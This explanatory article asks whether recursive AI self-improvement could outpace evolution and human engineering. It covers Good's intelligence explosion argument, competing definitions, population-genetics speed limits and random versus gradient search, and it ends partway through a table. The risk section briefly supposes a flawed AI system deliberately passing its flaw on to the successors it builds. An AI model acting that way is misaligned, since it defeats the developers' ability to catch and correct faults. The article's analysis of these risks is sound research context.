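# Could self-improving AI outpace human-directed development? Evolution, design and compounding improvement compared

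## The claim that machines can design faster than evolution or people

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Some computer scientists, philosophers and economists think this could make AI advance far faster than any earlier design process, including biological evolution and human engineering, which together produced nearly everything complicated on Earth. Others expect the gains to run out early or be limited by slow experiments and scarce computing power. The question is no longer purely speculative. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

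### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, though Gizmodo's includes it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (reproduced on organism.earth).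 That forecast failed, but his argument is about what would follow if one were built, so it does not depend on the date.

The argument that a machine can design a better machine has a gap, because it doesn't establish how much better the new machine will be or how long the work will take. If each gain is half the previous one, even an endless series of improvements adds up to only twice the first gain. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and treats its truth as an open, quantitative question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence.

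Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences, puts evolution and engineering on a common scale. It describes both as processes that hit very small targets in a large search space. The search space is the set of all designs that a search process could in principle reach. A random arrangement of a car's parts will almost never roll, so any process that reliably produces cars, or cats, must work better than random assembly.

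Natural selection can produce good designs without foresight, as an example with paper aeroplanes illustrates. Suppose someone who knows nothing about flight folds twenty planes with small accidental differences, throws them all, keeps the one that flies farthest and folds twenty rough copies of it. After many rounds the planes fly well, though the person still doesn't know why. This process of making many altered copies of a design and keeping those that do better is called variation and selection. Fitness is the measure used to select copies, which is the distance flown in this example and the number of offspring in biology. The accidental differences are blind variation, meaning changes made without information about which of them will help. A second person, who knows that a tail-heavy plane stalls, might slip a paper clip onto the nose. That single change may improve the plane as much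 as dozens of the first person's throws.

The debate compares three designers. The first is natural selection, which is a designer only figuratively because it has no goal. The second is people, who in human-directed development choose the goals, the ideas and which changes to keep. The third is AI systems that improve AI systems. This is not clearly separate from human-directed development, because people at AI companies still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success, even where AI agents design and run the experiments.

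According to Yudkowsky, natural selection needs hundreds of generations to have any effect and millions of years to build a complex design from nothing, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky puts more weight on whether the process of improvement itself improves. Natural selection greatly improved organisms, but the process changed only rarely, such as when sex arose. Human science likewise accumulated discoveries while the brain stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky concedes that this is "still mere analogic reasoning", fit at best for qualitative predictions.

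In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, match three routes of AI improvement to three kinds of human evolution. Changes to code and hardware designs correspond to genetic change, reusable data and tools to culture, and division of labour among AI systems to cooperation. Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation drove most recent human progress. AI code can be edited quickly and precisely, so the "genetic" route could matter much more for machines. However, being able to edit a system doesn't mean knowing which edits will help, and today's AI systems have no special insight into how they work.

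### Three separate claims

The idea that machines can outpace both evolution and people combines three statements, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Informed search gains more per trial than blind variation.
- Machines run trials faster and more cheaply than people.
- The gains feed back into the search and compound.

The paper clip example illustrates the advantage of informed search. The size of that advantage depends on the quality of the information, and a designer with a wrong theory of flight may do worse than someone who folds at random. Engineers and AI systems can both use knowledge in ways natural selection can't, so the example doesn't show which of the two is better.

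The speed and cost of design can be measured in trials per day and per dollar. Software can simulate thousands of paper planes while a person folds one. AI may also make it possible to add researchers quickly. Keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could increase its number of AI researchers about 20-fold within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Both estimates assume AI systems that match expert researchers, and the larger one also assumes that they cost no more to run than today's systems. Even with such systems, some trials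 would take a long time because they involve more than thinking. Training a new model can take three months or more, and making a new chip requires a factory.

Improvements compound only when each one helps produce the next. A better AI system can help build its successor, whereas a better paper plane can't help fold another. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They acknowledge that older technologies have loops too, as when better chips run better chip-design software. But they argue that AI may differ in the share of the work involved, because as AI systems take over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the process that produces the next. They also identify four frictions that work against this: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data,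 tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time.

Even a good search process can fail to produce compounding improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) imagines applying an optimizing compiler to its own code. A compiler translates programs into a form a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes them more efficient. In his illustration, the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gain falls to zero. This happens even though the changes are informed and the trials run at machine speed, because a faster compiler only finds the same improvements sooner.

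A search can improve itself without foresight. Sexual reproduction, for example, arose through blind variation and then changed how selection worked on later generations.

Designing faster than evolution also doesn't imply designing faster than engineers. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a programmer does in an afternoon what takes natural selection a million years. A machine that needed ten years for the same design would be 100,000 times faster than natural selection but about 20,000 times slower than the programmer. Outpacing evolution is therefore a weak test, at least for the kinds of design that people already do well. An AI system has to outpace human research teams, which is much harder.

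### What the terms mean

Writers on this subject use the same few terms for different things, so some of the disagreement over whether self-improvement has already begun is about what those terms mean.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies most. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to everything from AI research in which people do almost all the work to research in which they do none, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that OpenAI reported "early signs" of it in today's systems. The two companies could agree on the facts and still make both statements if they define the term differently. Yampolskiy's definition is stricter than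 either company's, requiring a system that "gets better at getting better" and escapes diminishing returns.

Recursive self-improvement also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. Automated research today looks more like what human researchers do: curating data, tuning parameters and adjusting training tasks. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a capable process turned on itself should either flatline or "FOOM", slang for a sudden runaway, with almost no chance of human-scale progress in between. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback, because the AI researcher is working on a system it does not understand. The all-or-nothing prediction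 therefore does not directly apply to what companies are now automating.

Ord's broad sense is the most useful for weighing evidence because it leaves open how much people contribute and whether the gains last. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a rising share of AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from automatability, the point at which AI systems could match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people employed well past that point.

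Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up although outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee it. A fully automated laboratory will still slow down if new ideas become harder to find faster than its automated researchers improve. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". Their rough calculation puts today's feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback is strengthening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly places the threshold at the point where added research productivity outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it could therefore arrive and AI progress could still slow down.

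"Intelligence explosion" usually refers to a very rapid, escalating rise in AI capability driven by this feedback, but definitions vary widely. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances compressed into months or less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defined it for interviewees as exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A burst that packed five years of progress into three months and then stopped would meet only Chan and colleagues' definition. Exponential growth at a constant rate is not an acceleration in Cunningham's terms, because the percentage gain per year never rises. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity; the model must stop matching reality before its curve reaches that point.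 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and a "singularity" as the supposed end state, though recursive self-improvement can occur without causing an intelligence explosion.

### Why speed matters for risk

Faster design could be riskier because the work that keeps a technology safe may not speed up too. Chan and colleagues note that AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. Ord expects safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding to fall behind in the same way, and larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones. A flawed system that builds its successors could also pass on the flaw, either deliberately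 or, as Anthropic warns, through rare faults that compound from one model to the next. And a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could turn that lead into a very large gap in capability. But AI can also speed up safety research, and in computer security, attack and defence might both move at machine speed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. That proportion is a poor guide to opinion across the field, because the interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited some of them for their published work on the subject. The academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

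### What evidence bears on each part

Evidence on the gain per trial comes from the mathematics of selection and search, which sets limits on what blind variation can achieve under stated assumptions, and from experiments that try blind and informed changes on the same problem. Evidence on how quickly trials run and what resources they use comes mostly from measuring the generation times of living things, the length of engineering projects, and the hours and computing power that people and AI systems spend on identical tasks. Fossils are of limited help, because a lineage that barely changed for ten million years may have had a slow search process or nothing to gain from change.

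Compounding is the hardest part of the claim to test, because a test needs several rounds in which each system helps build a better one. Programs that modify themselves provide small examples. Growth models show how large the returns would have to be for improvement to compound, and economic estimates from past AI research suggest whether actual returns are that large. Only AI companies' internal records capture the process directly, and Chan and colleagues find that the companies' public reporting of these records is incomplete and uneven.

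## How much natural selection can add in one generation

The standard argument that evolution is slow starts with one helpful mutation in one animal. Biologists write the size of its advantage as s. If carriers leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as non-carriers, s is 0.03, which is large for a mutation. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) works through two formulas from population genetics that give the mutation's prospects.

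The chance that the mutation survives is about 2s, or 6 percent here. At first only one copy exists, and its carrier may die before breeding or not pass it on, so about 94 out of 100 such mutations disappear even though they would have helped. In the simplest models, a mutation with no effect takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, so among 100,000 animals a 3 percent advantage raises the chance of taking over about 6,000-fold. The 2s approximation holds only for small advantages and large populations.

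A mutation with advantage s that does survive needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a whole population of N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so getting from one copy to half the population takes roughly ln(N)/s generations. Getting from half to everyone takes as long again, because the old version declines as slowly as the new one grew. For N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, the total is about 768 generations, or some 15,000 years at 20 years per generation. Population size matters little, since the total for 500,000 animals would be only 875 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more, and a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations to spread.

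The mutation also has to occur before it can spread. Mammals miscopy roughly one DNA base (a single letter of the genetic code) in 100 million per generation. At that rate, a particular change turns up in a population of 100,000 about once in 1,000 generations. If it has a 6 percent chance of surviving each time, the average wait for a copy that survives is nearly 17,000 generations, about twenty times as long as the mutation then takes to spread. The wait is shorter if many different changes would have the same effect.

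Mutations that depend on each other take even longer to spread. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also carry mutation A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of survival is 0.1 percent. In practice, B spreads only once A is common. Yudkowsky adds up many such delays to estimate that a complex design takes millions of years.

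### Many mutations at once

Unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, so the time one mutation takes doesn't determine how fast a species can change. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many could spread together. For a new gene to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die early or have fewer young, and Haldane counted these losses as "selective deaths". The total for one replacement hardly depends on s, because a weaker advantage causes fewer selective deaths per generation but over more generations. Haldane put the total at about 30 times the population size. He also assumed that a species could sustain selective deaths equal to about 10 percent of its population in each generation, which allows one replacement every 300 generations.

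Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, describe how later work revised this limit. In 1970 Warren Ewens pointed out that Haldane had compared the average animal with an ideal one carrying every helpful gene in circulation, which probably doesn't exist. Comparing it with the best living animal instead cut the interval to about 20 generations for mutations with a 1 percent advantage. A separate argument, based on the limited number of offspring that parents can produce, gave about 97. Both estimates kept Haldane's assumption that 10 percent of deaths are selective. Matheson and colleagues checked that figure against data on 517 genetic varieties of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight different conditions, and found that between 8.5 and 95 percent of deaths were selective. The result may not hold for mammals, because these were experimental plots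 and the plant makes a great many seeds, but it removes the main reason for treating 300 generations as a law. They also conclude that no general formula for a speed limit exists when selection acts at several stages of life.

### Counting the gain in bits

Counting gene replacements gives a trivial change the same weight as an important one. A second line of work measures the gain in bits instead. A bit is the information needed to halve the number of remaining possibilities, so picking one option out of 16 takes four bits.

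Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), defined the information in a genome by how unlikely that genome would be to arise by chance. A gene that starts in one of every 1,024 individuals and spreads to all of them adds ten bits. By Haldane's reckoning, in the simplest case, the spread requires selective deaths equal to 6.9 times the population, since ln(1,024) is 6.9. This multiple is called the cost of selection, and each unit of it yields 1.44 bits whatever the gene's starting frequency. Kimura estimated that natural populations bear a cost of about 0.2 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation and about 100 million bits since animal life diversified 500 million years ago. Later writers usually credit Kimura with a limit of one bit per generation. That is the maximum for a population that doubles each generation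 and in which selection alone decides which half survives, because the cost is then ln(2), or 0.69.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar bound, first published in 1995, on information expressed in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and all its descendants have blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also counts as one bit. Worden's limit on the long-run gain is log2(b/2) bits per generation, where b is the number of offspring per mating pair. If a pair has 16 offspring and two survive on average, selection can keep one in eight, which is three halvings, or three bits. With four offspring, the limit is one bit. The limit covers all of the species' traits combined. Gains can exceed it for short periods, as when a mole's descendants regain eyes whose genetic instructions had only been switched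 off. Worden concedes that the original mathematics was not rigorous.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure in 1999. In his model, as described by Worden, who criticizes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If the bits start out random, the average animal has G/2 good ones, and individuals differ from that average by an amount on the order of √G. Removing the less fit half therefore raises the average by a similar amount. Without sex, the survivors' young are near copies of their parents, so the population soon becomes uniform and the gain falls to about one bit per generation. Sex reshuffles the parents' genomes and restores the variation, so the next round of selection gains just as much, on the order of 10,000 bits for a genome of 100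 million.

Part of the gap between 10,000 bits and one arises because MacKay counts correct bits, and a random genome already has half its bits right without any selection. The computer scientist Chris Watkins proposed a stricter measure in his 2008 paper *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding flies, and a friend outside who catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection has put into the genome is what the friend can learn from it about the prisoner's choices.

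In MacKay's model, sex breaks the one-bit limit, but not immediately. The first cull raises the share of good bits from 50 percent to about 50.004 percent, and by Watkins's formula a single genome then carries only about half a bit of message. But the message grows with the square of the number of generations as long as the spread lasts. By the hundredth generation, each generation adds roughly 90 bits, and by the thousandth, roughly 900.

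### Testing Worden's objection

Worden replies that MacKay's model doesn't describe any living thing, because the effects of genes do not simply add up. The way a protein folds is not the sum of separate effects from each letter of its gene. The Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that cells use to release energy, needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness looks more like a product than a sum. In an eye or a brain, one misconnected part can ruin the whole organ.

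Genes that multiply fitness produce the same kind of ranking as genes that add to it, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A cull of the lower half depends only on that ranking, so it works the same way in both cases. The exception is when one bad gene brings the product close to zero. Animals with such genes die early, so most of the variation left in a healthy population comes from genes that each change fitness a little.

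Breeding tests this more directly. According to Barton (2022), in *The "New Synthesis"*, artificial selection on almost any trait, in almost any large enough population, produces a steady response for at least hundreds of generations. Most of that response comes from reshuffling the variation present at the start, which is MacKay's mechanism. The model breeders rely on treats a trait as the result of very many genes with tiny effects. Barton explains that the model still works when genes interact, as long as the variation within the population is small compared with the extremes that could eventually evolve from it. Dairy breeders who combined this approach with DNA markers doubled the rate at which milk yields rise.

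However, breeders mostly change the amount of something that already exists, such as how much milk a cow gives, rather than produce new organs. Barton also doubts that the model holds over evolutionary timescales, and under its assumptions the total change from existing variation cannot exceed about 2N times the change in the first generation. Worden's objection is therefore fair for new structures whose parts are useless separately, but wrong as a general dismissal of MacKay.

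Worden's worked example has a similar limitation. In it, a fish evolves a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. Since no animal would get all 40 bits right by luck, the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2 percent. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and its descendants need about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread. But sex lets many improvements spread at the same time, even if each spreads no faster. If the ten stages could all start at once, the same 40 bits would take 130 generations. The example therefore shows how slow evolution is when each improvement depends on the last, but it doesn't establish a limit on the total rate.

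### A general bound

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a limit on how much information selection can add in one generation, whether selection is weak or strong. They measure this information by comparing two sets of imaginary replays of evolution, one with selection and one without, in which mutation and chance work the same way. The more the outcomes of the two sets differ, the more information selection has added. Selection adds two bits if it always puts the same letter at a place where all four DNA letters would otherwise be equally likely, and a fraction of a bit if it only makes one letter somewhat more common.

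They apply this measure to the genetic make-up of the whole population, to the genome of one random member, and to that member's traits. Traits can't contain more of this information than the genome, and the genome can't contain more than the population, so a limit on the population also limits the information in traits, which is the kind Worden cares about.

The gain in one generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies within the population. It is zero if every animal is equally fit and one if half the population produces all the offspring. The number of offspring that parents can produce limits C, much as it limits the gain in Worden's formula. The bound grows with N because each new generation requires kN separate draws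 of a parent, and selection biases each draw.

How close a population can come to the bound depends on the strength of selection. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a single copy of a good gene. The gene is certain to take over in one generation only if no other member breeds. That gains log2(100), or 6.6 bits, but C is also 6.6, so the yield is one bit per unit of fitness variation. Most of this selection affects how quickly the gene spreads rather than whether it does. Very weak selection, which only slightly raises the gene's chance of taking over, yields up to N bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues explain the much stricter early limits by the fact that Kimura and Worden used models without chance.

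A gene under such weak selection contributes almost nothing by itself, so the advantage appears only when selection acts on very many genes at once. In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, selection was so weak that each gene held only 0.088 bits. Together the genes held 88 bits despite constant mutation, and this required only 0.0012 bits of fitness variation per generation. Under strong selection, however, genes interfere with one another, because when an animal dies from one bad gene, its good genes are lost too.

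Under this bound, a population of 10,000 with a C of only 0.03 could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, so one bit per generation is not a universal limit. At 600 bits per generation, a million generations would add 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could physically store. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong, and selection that changes direction reverses earlier gains. Their result is an upper limit, and they do not estimate how far below it any real species falls.

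### The 25-megabyte argument

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky treated one bit per generation as a limit and used it to calculate how much meaningful information the human genome can hold. The calculation relies on a rule called "one mutation, one death". When a population is in balance, deaths must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors create them. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one may spread to thousands before it kills anyone, but each leads to about one death in the end. Every meaningful base therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it. With one bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million bases, Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. The full genome has 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, so nearly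 all of it would have to be junk.

Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the expected result. Another contributor, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection can protect scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple the limit instead of doubling it, and the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation in a note added to the post.

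A summary on the discussion site LessWrong explains the mistake. Removing each mutation may take one death, but one death can remove many mutations. If animals carry n harmful mutations on average, some will have more and some fewer by chance, and the difference between the worse and better halves of the population is about √n. Removing the worse half therefore lowers the average by roughly √n, which may be far more than one. This works only with sexual reproduction, which keeps producing animals with more mutations than average. Watkins derived the same inverse-square law mathematically. Without sex, the limit is only about log(N) divided by the error rate, which is not far from Yudkowsky's figure.

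The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested one loophole in the comments under the post. A genome might contain an error-correcting code, redundancy that lets engineers recover a message after some of its symbols change. Aaronson thought it unlikely that natural selection could use one, and Yudkowsky agreed. But Watkins's best case is a very long genome in which selection only weakly determines each element, and Watkins describes such genomes as, in a sense, error-correcting codes.

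The simulation and Watkins's formula both assume additive fitness, so they show only that the argument fails to rule out a human genome holding more than 25 megabytes. According to Hledík and colleagues, less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection. Fifteen percent would be about 110 megabytes at two bits per base. They expect the true content of those regions to be lower, because many different sequences would work equally well. But regions without detectable selection could together hold a good deal of information.

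### Peaks that evolution cannot reach

Limits in bits cap how strongly selection can act, but they don't determine whether it will keep raising fitness. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape where each location is a possible genome and the height is its fitness. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. The traditional view was that, unless some other force interferes, a population reaches a nearby peak fairly quickly, even if a higher one exists elsewhere.

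Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, proved that this is false for some landscapes. These landscapes are hard because the effects of genes depend on one another, so a change may help or harm depending on the rest of the genome. Some have only one peak, which a population can reach through single improvements, but the route may wind so much that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the route doubled in length with every two genes added, 100 genes would require about a million billion steps.

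More rugged fitness landscapes contain pairs of mutations that are each harmful alone but helpful together. On the hardest of these landscapes, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, even if it sometimes moves to lower fitness. This result depends on a standard but unproven assumption in the theory of computation.

A population on a hard landscape may keep finding better genomes indefinitely, with gains that shrink slowly. Kaznatcheev notes that long-term evolution experiments have found a similar pattern. Larger populations or stronger selection would not remove the obstacle. How common hard landscapes are in nature is still an open question, though Kaznatcheev suggests candidates ranging from single genes to animals that learn. The theorem shows what can happen, but it doesn't show that this is why any particular lineage evolves slowly.

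### Why the limits do not carry over to machines

The mathematics supports the claim that natural selection is slow at building things whose parts depend on one another, since each part must arise and spread before the next one is useful. But selection may be quite fast, at least for a while, when it acts on thousands of existing genes at once in a large sexual population.

Most of these limits depend on how animals breed. The first example takes 768 generations because a gene can spread only through its carriers' children, whereas a programmer who finds a better version of a program can copy it over all the others in one step. People already learn in a way that the genetic limits don't cover. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope assumes two updates to the brain per second and a generation of 20 years, which gives about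 1.2 billion updates per person per generation. An update is not a bit of useful design, so dividing that number by Kimura's or Worden's wouldn't give a ratio of speeds.

Some of the mathematics also applies to computers. If a program improves designs by variation and selection, and its population breeds as the models assume, it is subject to the bound of Hledík and colleagues, with N as the number of designs in each round. But the bound is per generation, and a generation of software might last one second, so 768 generations would take about 13 minutes. Kaznatcheev's result for rugged landscapes is about computation, so a computer searching the hardest of them would do no better than evolution. However, none of the formulas has a term for what a designer knows about a problem before making a change.

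## How blind and informed search compare in theory

We can measure how much a designer's knowledge helps by giving several search methods the same problem and counting the trials each one needs. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised a convenient problem in 1986, when he asked how long random changes would take to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, including spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols.

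### Guessing and accumulating

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares the problem to a combination lock with one wheel per character and calculates how long different ways of opening it would take. The crudest method is to spin every wheel each time until all the characters are right at once, which takes 27²⁸ spins on average, or about 10⁴⁰. In a cumulative search, a wheel stops once it shows the right character, and only the others spin again. If the characters can come right in any order, the lock opens after about 106 steps. If they must come right from left to right, as when each part of a design is useless until the one before it works, it takes 729 steps.

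Arthur's formula for the ordered search is L/p − (L − 1), where L is the length of the line and p is the chance that a wrong character is corrected in one step. For the unordered search it is roughly (ln L + 0.577)/p. The figures of 729 and 106 are for a search that redraws every wrong character at each step from all 27 symbols, so p is 1/27. If it redrew only a tenth of them per step, both searches would take about ten times as long. The unordered formula assumes that two characters are rarely corrected in the same step. This isn't quite true here, but the error is small, as an exact calculation gives about 105 steps.

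The assumption that correct characters stay fixed matters much more. If the search also redraws each correct character one time in ten, it loses them so quickly that only about eight of the 28 are right at any moment, and the whole line takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps to appear. Arthur estimates that progress on a line of this length accumulates only if the loss rate is no higher than about 1 in 700 per step.

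The lock also gives more help than nature does, because it shows which characters are right, whereas an animal's survival depends on all its genes together. In a fairer test, the search would receive only the total number of correct characters. If it then redraws one random character at a time and undoes any change that lowers the total, it needs about 2,970 steps, which is still tiny compared with 10⁴⁰. Knowledge could reduce that number further by a factor of 2,970 at most, since even someone who recognises the quotation needs one trial to enter it.

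Adding more searchers does little to help random guessing. With a 26-letter alphabet, a billion searchers making a billion guesses each could expect to find a target line of only 12 letters. Cumulative selection works even with a single searcher, so the largest reduction in guesses comes from keeping partial successes. Natural selection already does this, which leaves foresight much less to add, at least on problems where every partial success raises the score.

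### Random steps and gradients

Each character in the weasel line is either right or wrong, but many designs have quantities that can change by small amounts, such as the billions of numerical parameters in a language model. For these, a search can use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the parameters improves the score fastest. Computers find it by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to get the slope for every parameter and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary trials.

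The simplest case is a round bowl in n dimensions, one for each parameter, with the best design at the bottom. Let the error be the squared distance from the bottom. The negative gradient points straight at the bottom, so one step of the right length finishes the search. Suppose instead that the search picks a direction at random and takes the best possible step along it, forwards or backwards. Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, show that such a step removes on average 1/n of the error. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared distance to the bottom is the sum of the squared distances along n directions at right angles to one another, and a step along one of them can remove only that direction's share, which averages 1/n of the total.

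A random step removes half the error on average with two parameters, but only a billionth of it with a billion parameters. At that rate, halving the error takes about 693 million steps, or 22 years at one step per second. Cutting the error to a thousandth takes ten times as long.

Real landscapes are harder for gradients too. If the bowl is a thousand times steeper in some directions than in others, the gradient points mostly across the bowl instead of along its length, and gradient search needs many steps. But stretching the bowl also slows random search. Stich and colleagues prove that on smooth bowl-shaped functions, random steps are slower than gradient steps by a factor of up to about n, because each trial returns one number while a gradient contains n. The average rate for random search is the same if it changes one randomly chosen parameter at a time.

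The penalty shrinks when few directions matter. Suppose the score depends on only 200 of the billion parameters, and equally on each. Changes to the other parameters then make no difference, so a random step removes 1/200 of the error on average, and the error halves after about 140 steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for adjusting a trained language model to a new task. Under the paper's assumptions, the slowdown depends roughly on the number of directions in which the landscape curves appreciably, not on the model's total number of parameters.

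There is good evidence that fine-tuning a model depends on only a small number of dimensions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that it needs far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a case in which changing 13 parameters was enough for a model to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. When Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters by random perturbation, the results were about as good as with gradients, or better, on 7 of 11 tasks. They ran 20,000 steps, against 625 with gradients. That is 32 times as many, far below the factor of 13 billion expected if the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of parameters. However, gradients had already done the model's main training, and the proof assumes such training.

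Running trials in parallel also shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total number of trials. If a search averages the results of K random directions before each step, the penalty falls from n to about n/K, as long as K is much smaller than n. With a billion parameters and 1,000 parallel trials, the penalty is still about a million. Averaging does make use of failures, though. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that improve even in rounds where all 30 random variants are worse than their parent. A search that kept only better variants would have kept none in those rounds.

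Often there is no gradient to follow. An engine can't have four and a half cylinders, and half a change to a line of code usually means nothing. A physical experiment returns a measurement but doesn't show how each part of the design affected it. Random trials still work because they need only a score, but jumps in the score make the search harder. When Malladi and colleagues tuned a smaller model to classify questions, random perturbation raised its accuracy from 32 percent to 94 percent using a smooth measure of error, but only to 69 percent using accuracy itself. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that averaged random changes can approach the gradient direction even for some functions with jumps, if the changes are small enough.

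Blind changes work especially badly on program code. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, argued that working programs are scattered through a huge space with no gradual path between them. In one experiment he cites, an evolutionary search needed just over six million generations to find a program that prints "I love all humans". Yampolskiy concluded that nobody had evolved a substantial program from scratch. Language models have since written such programs, but they do it by predicting what working code looks like, so their success doesn't refute his point about blind mutation.

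### Chaitin's three scenarios

In Gregory Chaitin's mathematical model of evolution, which Martin-Delgado (2011) describes in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution*, programs improve steadily through random changes. Each organism is a program that contains an estimate of Ω, the chance that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. No program can compute Ω to unlimited accuracy, so the estimate can always be improved. It starts too low. Mutation number k adds 1/2ᵏ to the estimate, and the new organism replaces the old one if its estimate is still below Ω.

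Chaitin compared how many mutations three strategies need to get N binary digits of Ω right. The figures below leave out constant factors.

| Digits (N) | Exhaustive search, about 2ᴺ | Random cumulative evolution, between N² and N³ | Intelligent choice of mutations, about N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 400 to 8,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10,000 to 1 million | 100 |
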